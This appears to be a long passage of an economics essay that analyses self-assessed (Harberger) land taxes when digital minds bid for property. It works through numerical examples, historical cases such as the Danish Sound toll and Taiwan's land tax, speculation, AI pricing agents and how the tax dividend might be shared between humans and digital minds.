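The $400,000 limit depends on Nora having to keep the same price all year. Posner and Weyl suggest that the tax could instead build up continuously, and that an owner who wanted to sell could let a program lower her price step by step until somebody bought.

This would help Nora a great deal if digital bidders watched the register constantly. Suppose her program declares a price of $6 million and lowers it to $400,000 over two weeks. Even if nobody buys, she owes only about $6,100 in tax for those two weeks. A bidder willing to pay $4 million would have to buy the house at about that price or risk losing it to someone else. It could wait for the price to fall further if it had no rivals, but probably not if it had many.

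An owner with a small income can therefore still sell her land for a high price, but she can't afford to keep declaring that price and stay there. Nora's $20,000 would pay the tax on a declared price of $4 million for about 36 days, which is plenty of time to sell to a fast buyer but much too short to go on living in the house. She also has to raise her price before somebody buys at the old one, so this works only for owners who know about the new bidders.

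### Borrowing against the sale

Nora might borrow the tax or insure against it, since she will probably be able to repay out of a large sale. Under the insurance that Posner and Weyl propose, she could declare $3 million and pay $20,000 of the tax herself, and the insurer would pay the other $130,000 in return for a share of any gain from a sale. A sale happens half the time and brings her $2.7 million more than her reservation value. The insurer breaks even, before its running costs, if it takes just under a tenth of that gain.

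She could trade more of the gain for more security. If she gave the insurer all of it, she could afford to declare a price of about $5.7 million, which would lower the chance of a purchase to 4.9 percent a year. She would then stay for about twenty years on average instead of about one. When somebody bought the house, she would receive $300,000 and the insurer $5.4 million.

That is a good result for an owner with $20,000 a year, but it depends on bids being spread out, because the insurer makes its money from the occasional buyer who will pay almost $6 million. If the bidders are copies of one mind, they may all value the plot at exactly $4 million. One of them would then buy it immediately at any lower price, while at any higher price nobody would ever buy, and the insurer would pay at least $180,000 a year and collect nothing. No policy would let Nora stay, though she could still sell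 for close to $4 million.

Such loans work only if the bids last. Suppose Nora declares $3 million and borrows $130,000 a year at 7 percent, a rate that American mortgages passed in the autumn of 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Existing home sales just hit their lowest level since 2010*). The house has only a 3 percent chance of still being unsold after five years, and even then she owes about $750,000, a quarter of the declared price. But if digital minds lose interest in the area and the highest bid drops back to $600,000, she owes more than anyone will pay for the house. After one such collapse, lenders would be slow to offer these loans again.

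For an owner who never wants to sell, a loan only postpones the problem. To declare $6 million, Nora has to borrow $280,000 a year, and at 7 percent interest her debt passes $6 million in less than fourteen years. If the land's value grows at the same rate as the interest, borrowing the whole tax adds debt equal to 5 percent of that value each year, so the debt takes twenty years to equal the value of the land, or forty years if the tax is 2.5 percent. On those terms, an owner of seventy-five could probably stay in her home for the rest of her life, leaving her children nothing, but an owner of thirty could not stay for life.

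Posner and Weyl would also let people deduct their debts from the value that is taxed, so a $1 million loan would save Nora $50,000 a year at a rate of 5 percent. But the lender would owe tax on the loan, which is its asset, and would presumably charge her more interest. Tideman and Mecherikunnel regard a mortgage lender as a part owner of the land and would bill it for part of the land tax. Under either proposal, the full tax on a $6 million price would still be due, and Nora's income would cover very little of it.

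### Buying back in

So far, $300,000 has been enough to compensate Nora for leaving. It may not be enough if digital bidders want land everywhere, because similar houses would then cost more too.

Suppose she sells for S, when a similar house costs H. She invests the money at a return of r a year, and land prices grow at a rate of g. After n years she can buy back in if

S × (1 + r)^n ≥ H × (1 + g)^n

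If S is $400,000 and H is $300,000, Nora can buy a similar house at once. If she waits, and her money grows at 8 percent a year while land prices grow at 10 percent, she will be unable to afford such a house in a little under sixteen years. If similar houses already cost $3 million and their prices grow at 5 percent, her money will take more than seventy years to catch up at 8 percent.

This test leaves out the rent a seller must pay before buying again. Once rent is included, the comparison between r and g matters less than it seems. Suppose similar houses cost $400,000, investors expect to earn 8 percent, land prices rise by 5 percent a year and the tax is 5 percent. The rise in value just covers a landlord's tax, so the landlord needs rent of 8 percent, or $32,000 a year. Nora sells for $400,000, earns $32,000 on the money and pays it all in rent. She also saves the $20,000 she would have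 owed in tax, so at the end of the year she has $420,000, which is what a similar house then costs.

Fast growth in land prices would not stop her from buying back, as long as investors expected it. If prices grew at 7 percent, for example, landlords would accept a lower rent because they would earn more from the rise in price, so she would keep up in the same way.

She loses out if she sells for less than the going price, or just before an unexpected rise. If similar houses cost $800,000 when she sells for $400,000, she earns $32,000, pays $64,000 in rent and saves $20,000. She ends the year with $388,000, while the house she wants costs $840,000, and the gap grows each year.

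An owner could protect herself by buying shares early enough in the companies bidding for land, since the same boom would raise the value of both the shares and the land. She can't easily do this if most of her savings are in her house. By the time she has the money from a forced sale, the shares may already have risen as much as the land.

### When the tax rate follows turnover

All these results depend on the tax rate, which digital bidders might push up. Weyl and Zhang recommend setting the rate at half the turnover rate, and a government could measure turnover in private markets once and leave the tax rate alone. But in the 2018 version of *Depreciating Licenses*, Weyl and Zhang target the turnover of the taxed licenses themselves, and Posner and Weyl would base each category's rate on its currently observed turnover. If officials keep updating the rate, a higher tax makes owners declare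 less, so more of them are bought out, and the rule then calls for a still higher tax.

In Nora's example, each extra percentage point of tax raises the chance of a purchase by half a point, as long as she can pay the bill. With the poorer bidders and no tax, turnover would be 25 percent a year, so the rule starts the rate at half of that, 12.5 percent. Turnover then rises to 31 percent, which raises the rate to nearly 16 percent, and the rate eventually settles at about 17 percent. With the richer bidders, the rate starts at 24 percent and settles at about 32 percent. Nora would then like to declare $2.2 million, but her $20,000 would cover the tax on a declared value of only $63,000.

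These rates are far too high to be realistic, because houses in the model change hands much more often than real ones. According to Redfin's *Only 28 Out of Every 1,000 U.S. Homes Changed Hands This Year* (2025), 2.8 percent of American homes changed hands in the first nine months of 2025, or about 3.7 percent at a yearly rate, the lowest in at least thirty years. Weyl and Zhang cite a longer-run figure of one sale every thirteen years, or 7.7 percent a year.

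The example becomes more realistic if a possible buyer comes only once every five years on average. With human bidders who would pay up to $600,000, turnover without the tax is then 5 percent, the figure Weyl and Zhang used. The rule sets the tax at 3.3 percent, and Nora declares $400,000. Each year she owes about $13,300, which she can afford, and has a 6.7 percent chance of losing the house.

Now suppose that bidders who would pay up to $6 million replace the human ones and bid no more often. At a tax rate of 3.3 percent, Nora can declare $600,000 with her $20,000, twice her reservation value. If the rate stays there, she has an 18 percent chance each year of selling for $300,000 more than the least she would accept. If officials respond to the 18 percent turnover by raising the rate to 9 percent, she can declare only $222,000. Turnover then rises a little more, and the rate settles at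 about 9.7 percent. At that rate, Nora has a 19 percent chance each year of having to sell for $207,000, $93,000 less than the least she would accept.

With the same bidders, she gains a lot under a fixed rate and loses a lot under a rate that follows turnover. The higher tax would also reduce bids, but even if the highest bid fell by half, she would still have a nearly 19 percent chance of losing the house. If she values the house at $300,000 only because a similar one costs that much in a town that digital minds don't want, the higher tax would lower that price to around $171,000, and she could replace what she lost. Owners who value their particular house would still bear the $93,000 loss, and so would everyone else if digital bidders want land in every town.

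An owner who can't afford to declare her reservation value may also have a reason to let the house decay. Weyl and Zhang consider the objection that owners would damage their property to deter buyers. They answer that, with a sensible tax rate, most owners declare more than the property is worth to them and so gain from a sale. This assumes that the owner can afford the tax on that price, and at 9.7 percent Nora can't. A leaking roof might discourage a human buyer, but it wouldn't discourage a digital mind that planned to demolish the house.

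Turnover is also an unreliable guide to how high the tax should be, because it depends on credit. Sales of existing American homes fell to a yearly rate of 3.75 million in October 2026, the lowest since 2010, which Mortgage News Daily's *Existing-Home Sales Sink to Lowest Level Since 2010* (2026) largely blames on mortgage rates. On a house at the median price of $416,700, a tax set at half the turnover rate would be about $16,000 a year with turnover of 7.7 percent, but about $7,800 with Redfin's figure of 3.7 percent. The tax would have halved mainly because borrowing had become expensive, even if owners were holding out for high prices as much as ever.

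People could also influence the rate deliberately. Posner and Weyl worry that owners in a small category might declare high prices to reduce turnover and so lower their tax. A group of digital buyers could instead raise the rate for a whole category by buying many houses quickly. This would force the remaining owners to declare less, making the next round of purchases cheaper. The buyers would pay the higher rate on the houses they already held, so this would be worthwhile only if they still had many left to buy. Once they owned most of the houses and declared prices that few others could afford, turnover would drop and the rate would fall, but that would not help the owners who had already sold.

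## Whether buyers would find and take underpriced holdings

Nora knew what digital bidders would pay and could not afford the tax on that amount. Other owners would declare too little because they had misjudged the market or forgotten to update the register, and some would do it deliberately to save tax. None of them would lose anything until a buyer noticed the low price. The scheme therefore depends on buyers to enforce it, although Harberger called it "self-enforcing". In the two best-known historical cases, the Danish Sound toll and Taiwan's land tax, the state was the only buyer.

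### The Danish Sound toll

From the 1420s until 1857, ships passing between Denmark and Sweden had to stop at Elsinore to pay the Danish king a toll. At first it was a fixed sum for each ship. A charge of 1 percent on the value of most cargoes followed in 1548, according to Gøbel (2010), in *Øresundstolden og dens regnskaber 1497-1857*. Officials had no easy way to value cargoes such as pepper and indigo, and skippers had an incentive to declare a low value. At least one king therefore claimed the right to buy the goods at whatever value the skipper declared. History Today's *Elsinore and the Danish Sound Dues* describes this as the best way to get honest declarations, provided the king had enough force to make the skipper sell.

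*Sound taxation?* (Haan, Heijnen and colleagues, 2012) found that the rule would not make skippers tell the truth but would still let the king collect the rate of tax he wanted. A shorter account, *De speltheorie van de Sonttol* (Haan, Heijnen and colleagues, 2008), gives the model. The skipper declares a value m for a cargo whose true value, v, only he knows. The king can either tax the cargo at a rate t and receive tm, or buy it for m and gain v − m. In either case, the skipper loses the amount the king gains.

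In the simplest equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, the skipper declares v/(1 + t). The king buys with probability t/(1 + t), whatever the skipper declares.

Suppose the cargo is worth 10,000 rigsdaler, the Danish currency, and the tax is 2 percent. The skipper declares about 9,804. The king gets 196 whether he taxes the cargo or buys it, so he is willing to choose at random, and he buys one cargo in 51. If the skipper declared only 5,000, he would pay 100 in tax most of the time but lose 5,000 one time in 51, so his average cost would still be 196.

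The result depends on the king buying that often. If he bought only one cargo in 200, again at random, an honest skipper would pay 199 on average, while one who declared almost nothing would lose about 50. Every skipper would then declare as little as he could. For random buying to deter this, the share of cargoes bought has to be roughly as high as the tax rate.

A king who could recognize a suspiciously low figure would need to buy fewer cargoes, because he could concentrate on those that seemed most undervalued. But Haan and colleagues assume that he doesn't try to estimate the value. They also note that his officials would have to store and resell everything they bought, so a cargo might be worth much less to him than to the skipper. He could still raise the revenue he wanted, but it would take a lot of paperwork.

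It is harder to establish how often any king bought a cargo than what the rule was. Ships made 1.8 million passages under the toll, so buying one cargo in 51 throughout would have meant about 35,000 purchases. Kings had less need to buy cargoes from the 1640s, when Denmark published lists of fixed charges for English and then Dutch cargoes. After that, the 1 percent charge on value applied only to goods missing from the lists. Gøbel writes that Dutch skippers also won the right to show their papers without a search.

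### Taiwan's declared land values

Sun Yat-sen wanted owners to value their own land partly because he thought official valuation on the English model would fail in China. In 1921 he said that ordinary people hated going to a government office and would not put up with two visits about one plot. Niou and Tan's *An analysis of Dr. Sun Yat-sen's self-assessment scheme for land taxation* (1994) examines his plan, which relied on the state's right to buy to discourage low declarations.

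Taiwan's government wrote the plan into law in 1954 and began applying it to sixty urban areas two years later. According to Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964), "technical difficulties" then kept the government from buying any land at the declared value. Under new rules in 1964, officials published an assessed value for each plot, and owners had a month to declare their own. If an owner declared less than 80 percent of the assessed value, the government could either buy the land at the declared value or tax the owner on the assessed one.

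| Value the owner declared in 1964 | Share of declarations |
|---|---|
| More than the assessment | 0.87% |
| Exactly the assessment | 34.55% |
| Exactly 80 percent of it | 64.44% |
| Less than 80 percent of it | 0.14% |

Nearly two-thirds of declarations were as low as they could safely be, even though a low figure could increase the owner's taxable gain on a sale. By 1978, about 97 percent of owners in Taipei were declaring exactly 80 percent. The legislature later decided that owners who declared nothing would be treated as having declared 80 percent, and in 1987 only 1.24 percent of owners made a declaration.

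*Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (Chang, 2012) examined declarations made under the rules of 1954 to 1977, when the declared value also determined what owners received if the state took their land. Most owners declared less than the market value, mainly because the chance of a taking was much lower than the tax rate. The Sound toll model predicts the same result when the king buys too rarely.

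The state could not easily have bought much more. 總統府公報's *實施都市平均地權條例* (1968), the statute as printed in the presidential gazette, provided for paying owners in cash up to NT$33,000 and increasingly in government bonds above that. An owner whose land cost the state NT$250,000 would have received about NT$62,000 in cash. Taipei can still buy land that owners declare at less than 80 percent of the posted value, under 臺北市政府's *臺北市實施照價收買土地作業程序* (2016), the city's procedure for such purchases. Owners can avoid a purchase by declaring 80 percent or by not replying.

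Taiwan also shows how quickly a declared price can go out of date. Between 1956 and 1964, the average value of urban land rose three- to sixfold, and in parts of Taipei more than tenfold. By 1964, an owner who had kept her 1956 figure would have been offering her land for a third to a sixth of its value. She was safe because only the government could buy at that price, and it wasn't buying. If any private bidder could have forced a sale, she would have had to watch the market.

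### Trials where any program can buy

A blockchain is a shared public ledger that can run programs, so it can carry out a forced purchase without a court or a land registry. In March 2019 the artist Simon de la Rouviere put a digital artwork on the Ethereum blockchain whose holder paid him a self-assessed tax of 5 percent a year. It showed that software could run the rules, but it is poor evidence of how people would price their homes.

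*Unihedge* (Corn and Rožman, 2021) describes a betting market that uses the tax. The market divides an asset's possible future prices into narrow bands and treats each band as a taxed lot that is always for sale. Whoever holds the winning lot at the end receives all the tax the holders have paid.

Suppose a trader declares $100 for a lot, and news then makes it worth $400. The first person to act on the news gets the lot for $100. Corn and Rožman count this as an advantage, because it rewards people for bringing information into the market early. On a register of homes, the same rule would reward whoever first read the plans for a new power line, at the expense of the people living beside the line.

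Other trials have failed. A commenter on Overcoming Bias who had been building games around the tax wrote that many had reached "broken states", mostly because very wealthy players skewed them. This is weak evidence because the commenter gave no figures, but it is the kind of failure that critics fear from digital bidders. No published study appears to report prices and turnover from a trial involving homes or things that people need for their work.

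### When a speculator can profit from a low price

Hanson expects speculators to find and buy underpriced property, which the Danish king and the Taiwanese government did poorly. A speculator would buy a house that looked underpriced and hope that the owner would pay more to get it back before the handover.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives the condition for this to pay on average:

Q(P2 − P1) > (1 − Q)(T + P1 − P0)

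P1 is the price the owner declared, and P2 is the higher price the speculator declares after buying. Q is the chance that the owner pays P2 to get the house back. If she doesn't, the speculator sells it to someone else for P0 and pays a transaction cost, T. The left side is the average gain from owners who buy back, and the right side is the average loss from those who don't.

Suppose Ruth would not leave her house for less than $400,000, although similar houses sell for $300,000. A speculator who buys it will offer to sell it back to her for $390,000. The table shows how likely Ruth must be to accept for the speculator to expect a profit.

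| Transaction cost (T) | Ruth declares $280,000 | Ruth declares $300,000 | Ruth declares $310,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 8% | 25% | 33% |
| $3,000 | Any chance | 3% | 14% |
| $300 | Any chance | 0.3% | 11% |

Cheaper transactions make a large difference to owners who declare the market price or less. Suppose a hundred owners each declare $300,000, and twenty of them would pay $390,000 to get their houses back. The speculator gains $1.8 million from those twenty. With a transaction cost of $30,000 per house, reselling the other eighty loses $2.4 million, so the plan fails. With a cost of $3,000 per house, reselling them loses only $240,000, and the plan makes more than $1.5 million.

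Hanson's condition leaves out the cost of finding such owners. If one house in a thousand is worth challenging and a person spends $50 checking each house, finding one costs $50,000 on average. Software that could check a house for a cent would reduce this to $10. Digital minds could therefore profit from errors too small or too rare for human speculators to pursue.

But Ruth can protect herself from speculators fairly cheaply. If she declares $340,000, even a speculator with no costs needs a 44 percent chance that she will buy the house back to break even, because anyone else will pay only $300,000 for it. The extra $40,000 costs her $1,000 a year at a tax of 2.5 percent. Because this protection comes from declaring more than the market price, it still works against speculators who are faster or have lower costs.

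It disappears when the market price itself changes. If an operator of server halls would pay $4 million for Ruth's plot, P0 is $4 million. A speculator who takes it for $340,000 makes over $3.6 million after a transaction cost of $30,000, even if Ruth doesn't want to buy it back. A gain that large would also pay for a lot of searching by human investors, slow as they are. The speed of digital minds matters most when pricing errors are small and in the first hours or days after a large change in value.

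People who want a house in the area but don't mind which one can speculate especially cheaply, since they were going to pay the cost of buying anyway. In a later post, Hanson imagines that 90 percent of owners would pay 1 percent of a house's value to get it back. A flexible buyer could go from house to house collecting this payment until an owner let one go. Hanson puts the average saving at 10 percent of the price, but it is closer to 9 percent, since on average nine owners pay before the tenth gives up the house. A digital mind that could put servers on any plot near a power line would be this type of buyer, and each of the nine owners would in effect pay it a fee for having declared too low a value.

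Hanson doubts that people will feel much sympathy for such owners, because they lied about what their property was worth to them. That criticism is fair to an owner who declares $280,000 to save tax when she would not leave for less than $400,000, but not to one who declared $400,000 truthfully before anyone had thought of building a server hall on her street.

Neighbors could also deter forced purchases by shunning the buyer, as Hanson's stamp collectors might. If this made a house worth $20,000 less to an outsider, owners could safely declare a value $20,000 lower. Hanson adds that shunning works badly against many newcomers who arrive together. It would not work at all against the owner of an unstaffed server hall, so a declared value that had been safe from human buyers for decades could suddenly be too low.

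### What software can't see in a house

Companies already use software to buy houses. The American property website Zillow bought homes at prices based partly on its own computer estimates and resold them. In November 2021 it announced it would stop, after writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million in a single quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

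Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru studied companies of this kind in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2020). The companies resold houses quickly and earned a spread of about 5 percent. They mainly bought houses that software could value accurately, in places where houses sold fast. Elsewhere they were at a disadvantage because sellers know things about their homes that the data leave out. A company that makes quick offers therefore tends to get the houses with leaks and bad neighbors, because the owners of those houses are happiest with the price.

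Under a self-assessed tax, owners could deliberately declare prices that look low but are more than their property is worth. Suppose similar houses sell for $400,000, but one has a basement that floods and is worth $320,000. If its owner declares $370,000, a program with no data on the basement will calculate that the house is underpriced by $30,000. A buyer who relies on that calculation loses $50,000, while the owner pays only about $100 a month in extra tax until someone buys the house.

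Programs would therefore have to account for the risk that a low price reflected a hidden defect. If every true bargain earned the buyer $30,000 and every flooded house lost $50,000, buyers would lose money on average once more than three in eight apparent bargains were flooded. This risk would protect honest owners who had slightly underpriced their houses by mistake, since a buyer could not tell those houses from the flooded ones. Posner and Weyl suggest letting possible buyers inspect a property for a small refundable fee, which would make the trap less effective but also weaken the protection for honest owners. Hanson would like a better solution but doesn't offer one.

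Better data would also help buyers find underpriced holdings. Chang argues on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that statistical models using large data sets can value real estate better than human appraisers. Software may still miss a damp smell or a noisy neighbor, but photographs, repair records and energy bills would give buyers some of the information that only the owner has now.

A bidder who plans to demolish the house does not need to know about the basement. A server hall depends on the plot's size, grid connection, planning rules and ground conditions, and a utility company may know more about most of these than Marta does. Hidden defects therefore protect owners less against digital minds that want the site than against families and investors who want the house.

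Some buyers may not care about a property's market value. Greg imagines a large technology firm forcing the sale of a startup's headquarters to shut down a competitor. The startup's declared price could be accurate for the building and still be far too low to deter a buyer who profits from the damage. Better valuation software or a careful owner wouldn't fix this, because the startup would have to know how much its rival would pay to shut it down.

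### How fast an error sells

In digital asset markets, software can find a pricing mistake, check it and buy within seconds. In December 2021 the owner of a Bored Ape, one of a series of collectible digital pictures, meant to list it for 75 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, but typed 0.75. The picture was worth roughly $300,000, and somebody bought it for about $3,000 before he could cancel. The buyer, almost certainly using a bot, had paid about $34,000 extra to have the purchase processed first, and soon listed the picture for nearly $250,000.

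The fee for going first was more than ten times the price of the picture. Competition among fast buyers raised what the winner spent on speed, but the owner still got only $3,000. The same would happen under a forced sale at the declared price. If ten digital minds noticed Marta's error at the same time, they might spend heavily to be first, and none of that money would go to her.

*Equitable Continuous Organizations with Self-Assessed Valuations* (Heaton and Green, 2022) examines all 11,358 purchases and sales in one part of The Graph, a service for searching blockchain data, from December 2020 to September 2021. Users bought shares in new collections of data, and the price rose automatically with each purchase. Heaton and Green classed anyone who bought within two minutes of a collection's launch as a speculator, since nobody could have studied the data that quickly.

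| | Paid in (millions of tokens) | Received (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers within two minutes | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Later buyers | 10.7 | 6.0 |

The fast buyers made 28 percent of the payments and received 44 percent of the proceeds. They gained 14 percent, while the later buyers got back 56 percent of what they had paid. Some later buyers may still have held shares they could sell, so their final losses were probably smaller. The results suggest that people who take time to consider what something is worth can lose a lot of money to programs that buy without doing so, although no owner in this market declared a price or faced a forced sale.

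Competition may not make errors harmless even after many years. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, examines two American investments that follow the same share index but whose prices briefly drift apart. As traders became faster, the typical opportunity to profit from a gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each opportunity hardly changed.

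Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, so that everyone who noticed an opportunity in the same short period would compete on price. A land register could similarly collect offers for a whole day and sell to the highest bidder, with the owner's declared price as the minimum. If ten independent bidders would each pay about $4 million for Marta's plot, she would lose her house but receive nearly that much, even though she had declared only $400,000.

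The auction would help less if the bidders cooperated. Ten copies of one mind could agree that only one of them should bid, and Marta would again receive $400,000. The auction would need at least two serious buyers competing with each other, which may be hard for officials to check. It would also give builders less reason to search for useful sites, because a rival could wait for them to bid and then offer slightly more.

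### AI agents that set prices for human owners

If owners lose because they are slow and poorly informed, they could let software set their prices. Hanson expects many owners to use a human agent or an app, often together with insurance against losing the property. Such apps would have plenty of data because everyone would be constantly declaring prices. Marta's app could read every planning notice, track every sale in her town, and raise her price while she slept.

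This would solve the simplest problem, a price the owner hasn't checked for years. Suppose a power company announces a new line and the value of Marta's plot rises from $400,000 to $500,000. Under continuous trading, her agent has to raise the price before anyone buys, so an agent that takes a second will lose to a bidder that takes a hundredth of a second. If purchases happen only once a day, that delay doesn't matter and a fairly ordinary agent is good enough. Limiting purchases to once a day could therefore protect her more than a cleverer agent would.

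The agent also has to be right more consistently than any one bidder. If it leaves her price too low on one day in a thousand, there is a 31 percent chance of this happening at least once in a year. A human buyer who checks the register occasionally would probably miss the low price, but a program that scans every price every day would find it. The agent could add 10 percent to her price as a safety margin, which would cost her $1,000 a year on a $400,000 house.

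Finding out what the house is worth to her is harder. Her agent needs to know this, although bidders don't, and she may not know it herself. The sums that people asked for in Nadler and Diamond's first experiment depended heavily on how the question was put. An agent could ask her in several ways and watch how she reacted to houses for sale elsewhere, but it would still be guessing how she would feel on the day she had to leave.

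Speculators could profit from what the agent learned. In Hanson's condition, a speculator who doesn't know how much Ruth wants to stay has to guess Q. If the speculator learns that her limit is $400,000, it can buy her house for $310,000, offer it back for $399,000 and be almost certain that she will pay. An agent that leaked her limit could therefore leave her worse off than having no agent. The company that ran the agent would also need to have no stake in the bidding, which would be hard to ensure if the same few companies supply AI to both sides.

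Most owners would probably accept whatever price the agent suggested, as Taiwan's owners accepted the value the law assigned when they declared none. The agents' designers would then in effect set prices for whole towns. If most agents ran on the same model and it failed to account for a new use for land, every house on Marta's street could be underpriced at once. When people set their own prices, their errors vary, so some neighbors would have declared high prices and a builder would have trouble buying the whole street.

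An agent as capable as the bidders does close the gap if the relevant facts are public, the agent can act on them before a purchase takes effect, and the owner can afford the tax on the right price. Even a perfect agent can't make that tax affordable. In Nora's case, it could only advise her to sell before somebody else forced her to.

Marta's agent also can't know what bidders have decided in private. A digital mind could keep a plan for server halls as secret as the Pennsylvania Railroad kept its plan for a station. Even if Marta's agent were just as capable as that bidder, it might see no reason to declare more than $400,000. Agents everywhere would raise their prices after the first surprising purchase in the town, but if a bidder bought a thousand plots in the same second, the agents for those plots would have no earlier purchase to learn from.

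A register could publish large orders a day before they took effect and let owners change their prices during that day. Every agent in the town would then know that somebody was assembling a site, and could work out which plots the buyer needed most. Nearly all owners could afford a day's tax on a very high price, since a tax of 2.5 percent a year on $4 million is only about $270 a day. They would therefore declare very high prices, and the buyer would face the holdouts that the forced sale was supposed to prevent.

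## Who would receive the tax revenue

If a digital bidder buys Marta's plot for $400,000 and then declares it worth $4 million, the yearly tax on it rises from $10,000 to $100,000. Marta doesn't receive the higher price, but if the extra $90,000 a year goes to humans, they still share in the land's new value after selling it. If most of the revenue goes to digital minds, humans may end up paying them part of the tax on the land that humans still hold.

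### How the tax divides what land yields

The bids for Nora's plot came from dividing its yearly yield, R (rent, or what its use is worth to the owner), by the sum of the return investors want, r, and the tax rate, t. This works because the yield has to cover both the return on the price, P, and the tax:

R = rP + tP, so P = R / (r + t)

The public collects tP, which is a share t / (r + t) of the yield. The tax lowers the plot's price by the same share, from R / r to R / (r + t).

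Marta's house yields $30,000 a year if investors want a return of 5 percent.

| Tax rate | Price | Yearly tax | Public's share of the yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600,000 | $0 | 0 |
| 2.5% | $400,000 | $10,000 | One-third |
| 5% | $300,000 | $15,000 | Half |
| 7% | $250,000 | $17,500 | 58% |
| 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | Two-thirds |

Posner and Weyl expect prices to fall by 50 to 75 percent, which fits this formula. A 5 percent tax halves prices if investors require a 5 percent return, and a 10 percent tax cuts them by three-quarters if investors require about 3.3 percent. According to a Quartz interview about *Radical Markets*, a 7 percent tax would move about two-thirds of all wealth into common ownership.

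Owners of capital receive about a third of national income. Posner and Weyl estimate that a tax taking between a third and two-thirds of this would raise roughly 10 to 20 percent of national income, if it covered factories, shares and machines as well as land. They add that the public's income would grow with capital's share of the economy. If AI raised that share to 90 percent, a tax of 2.5 percent would collect 30 percent of national income.

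The formula also shows who gains when Marta has to sell at $400,000. A digital buyer who would pay $4 million expects the plot to yield $300,000 a year, $270,000 more than it yields as a home. At 5 percent, that increase is worth $5.4 million. The buyer gets $3.6 million of it, and the public gets $1.8 million through an extra $90,000 a year in tax. Marta gets only her share of whatever the public receives. If she had declared $4 million in time, she would have received the $3.6 million instead of the buyer, and the public would still have received its $1.8 million.

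### Who loses when the law passes

Marta's house is worth $600,000 before the tax is enacted. On the day the law passes, its price drops to $400,000. A later buyer owes $10,000 a year in tax but pays $200,000 less for the house, and so earns the same 5 percent as on any other investment. Marta bears the whole loss because she owns the house at enactment. If she has a $450,000 mortgage, she now owes more than the house is worth, and Tideman and Mecherikunnel point out that owners in this position have a reason to default.

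Who bears the loss therefore depends on when legislators pass the tax. Humans bear nearly all of it if they own nearly all the land at that time, while digital minds bear half if they already own half the land by value.

Posner and Weyl accept that the losers would include the rich and many elderly people who live on income from capital. They reply that a homeowner would pay less for her next home, and that the government could phase the tax in and compensate people who lost overall.

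Compensating Marta in full for her $200,000 loss would take all the tax from the house, because borrowing that sum at 5 percent would cost the government $10,000 a year, exactly what it collects. If yields never changed, compensating every owner in full would use up all the revenue. But if the plot later yields $300,000 a year to a digital owner, the tax rises to $100,000 while the cost of compensating Marta stays at $10,000. A government could then repay the original owners and still share out most of what digital minds added to the value of the land.

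Prices may not fall as the formula predicts. A Danish reform in 2007 made groups of neighboring municipalities replace their separate land tax rates with a single one, so the tax rose in some places and fell in others. *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (Høj, Jørgensen and Schou, 2018) found that house prices changed by the full value of the expected change in future taxes. *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* (Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding, 2024) studied the same reform over a longer period, comparing repeat sales of the same homes in bordering municipalities, and found no effect on prices. Its results are consistent with full adjustment only if buyers discount future taxes at 8 percent a year or more, well above most estimates for housing.

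Nielsson and colleagues suggest that Danish rent rules, which commonly let landlords add the tax to the rent, may explain this. Tenants and later buyers would then share the burden. If prices didn't fall under a self-assessed tax either, Marta would owe $15,000 a year on $600,000, and her buyer would owe the same without having paid less for the house. Neither study shows what would happen under a tax with forced sale, but their conflicting findings are a reason not to assume that future buyers would escape the cost.

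### A dividend for humans only

If the world's land were worth $200 trillion and taxed at 2.5 percent a year, the tax would raise $5 trillion annually. Divided equally among eight billion humans, that would be $625 each. If 72 billion digital minds also qualified, each recipient would get $62.50.

The next table shows what the average human gains or loses each year after paying the tax, assuming total revenue stays the same whoever holds the land.

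| Share of taxed land that humans hold | Dividend to humans only | Equal dividend to every mind |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Gains $62.50 | Loses $500 |
| 50% | Gains $312.50 | Loses $250 |
| 10% | Gains $562.50 | Breaks even |
| 1% | Gains $618.75 | Gains $56.25 |

If only humans receive the dividend, humans as a group can't lose from the payments, because they get back everything they pay plus everything digital minds pay. Their net gain from the payments grows as they sell land. If humans and digital minds all receive an equal dividend, humans gain only if their share of the population is larger than their share of the land. In this example, humans are a tenth of the population. While they hold half the land, they pay $2.5 trillion and receive $500 billion, and the other $2 trillion goes to digital minds.

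Digital landowners give up less than these figures suggest. A digital mind that foresees the tax pays less for the land, so the human who sells to it bears part of the cost. To that extent, the dividend moves money from human landowners to other humans, many of whom rent their homes. Humans gain more clearly when the land's yield rises in a way nobody foresaw. If the yield of Marta's plot doubles to $600,000 a year after she sells it, the tax doubles to $200,000. After an ordinary sale with no tax, humans would get none of that increase.

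The revenue also depends on competition among digital minds. If only copies of one mind could pay more than $500,000 for the plot, they could agree not to buy from each other. The copy that owned the plot could then declare just over $500,000 and pay about $12,500 a year in tax instead of $100,000. A government could respond by buying the plot itself at the low price, as Sun Yat-sen intended, and leasing it out.

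There is also a moral objection to paying only humans. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. An emulation of Marta's brain that remembered the house and paid tax on it would receive nothing, while Marta would receive $625. States already favor their own citizens over foreigners who are poorer and no less deserving, which might serve as a precedent for favoring humans. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. They add that a digital colleague or adviser may belong to our society more fully than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

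### An equal dividend and the cost of copying

If every mind receives the same amount, whoever makes a copy gains another dividend. Suppose the simplest mind that qualifies costs $10 a year to run. At a dividend of $62.50, each new copy brings in $52.50 more than it costs, and copying stays profitable until there are 500 billion recipients and the dividend has fallen to $10. Humans would then receive $80 billion of the $5 trillion, and the rest would just cover the running costs of minds made to collect the dividend.

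Shulman and Bostrom predict that any basic income humans share equally with fast-copying minds will fall below what a human needs to live. Dividing the money by need instead would be worse for humans, because digital minds cost so much less to keep alive.

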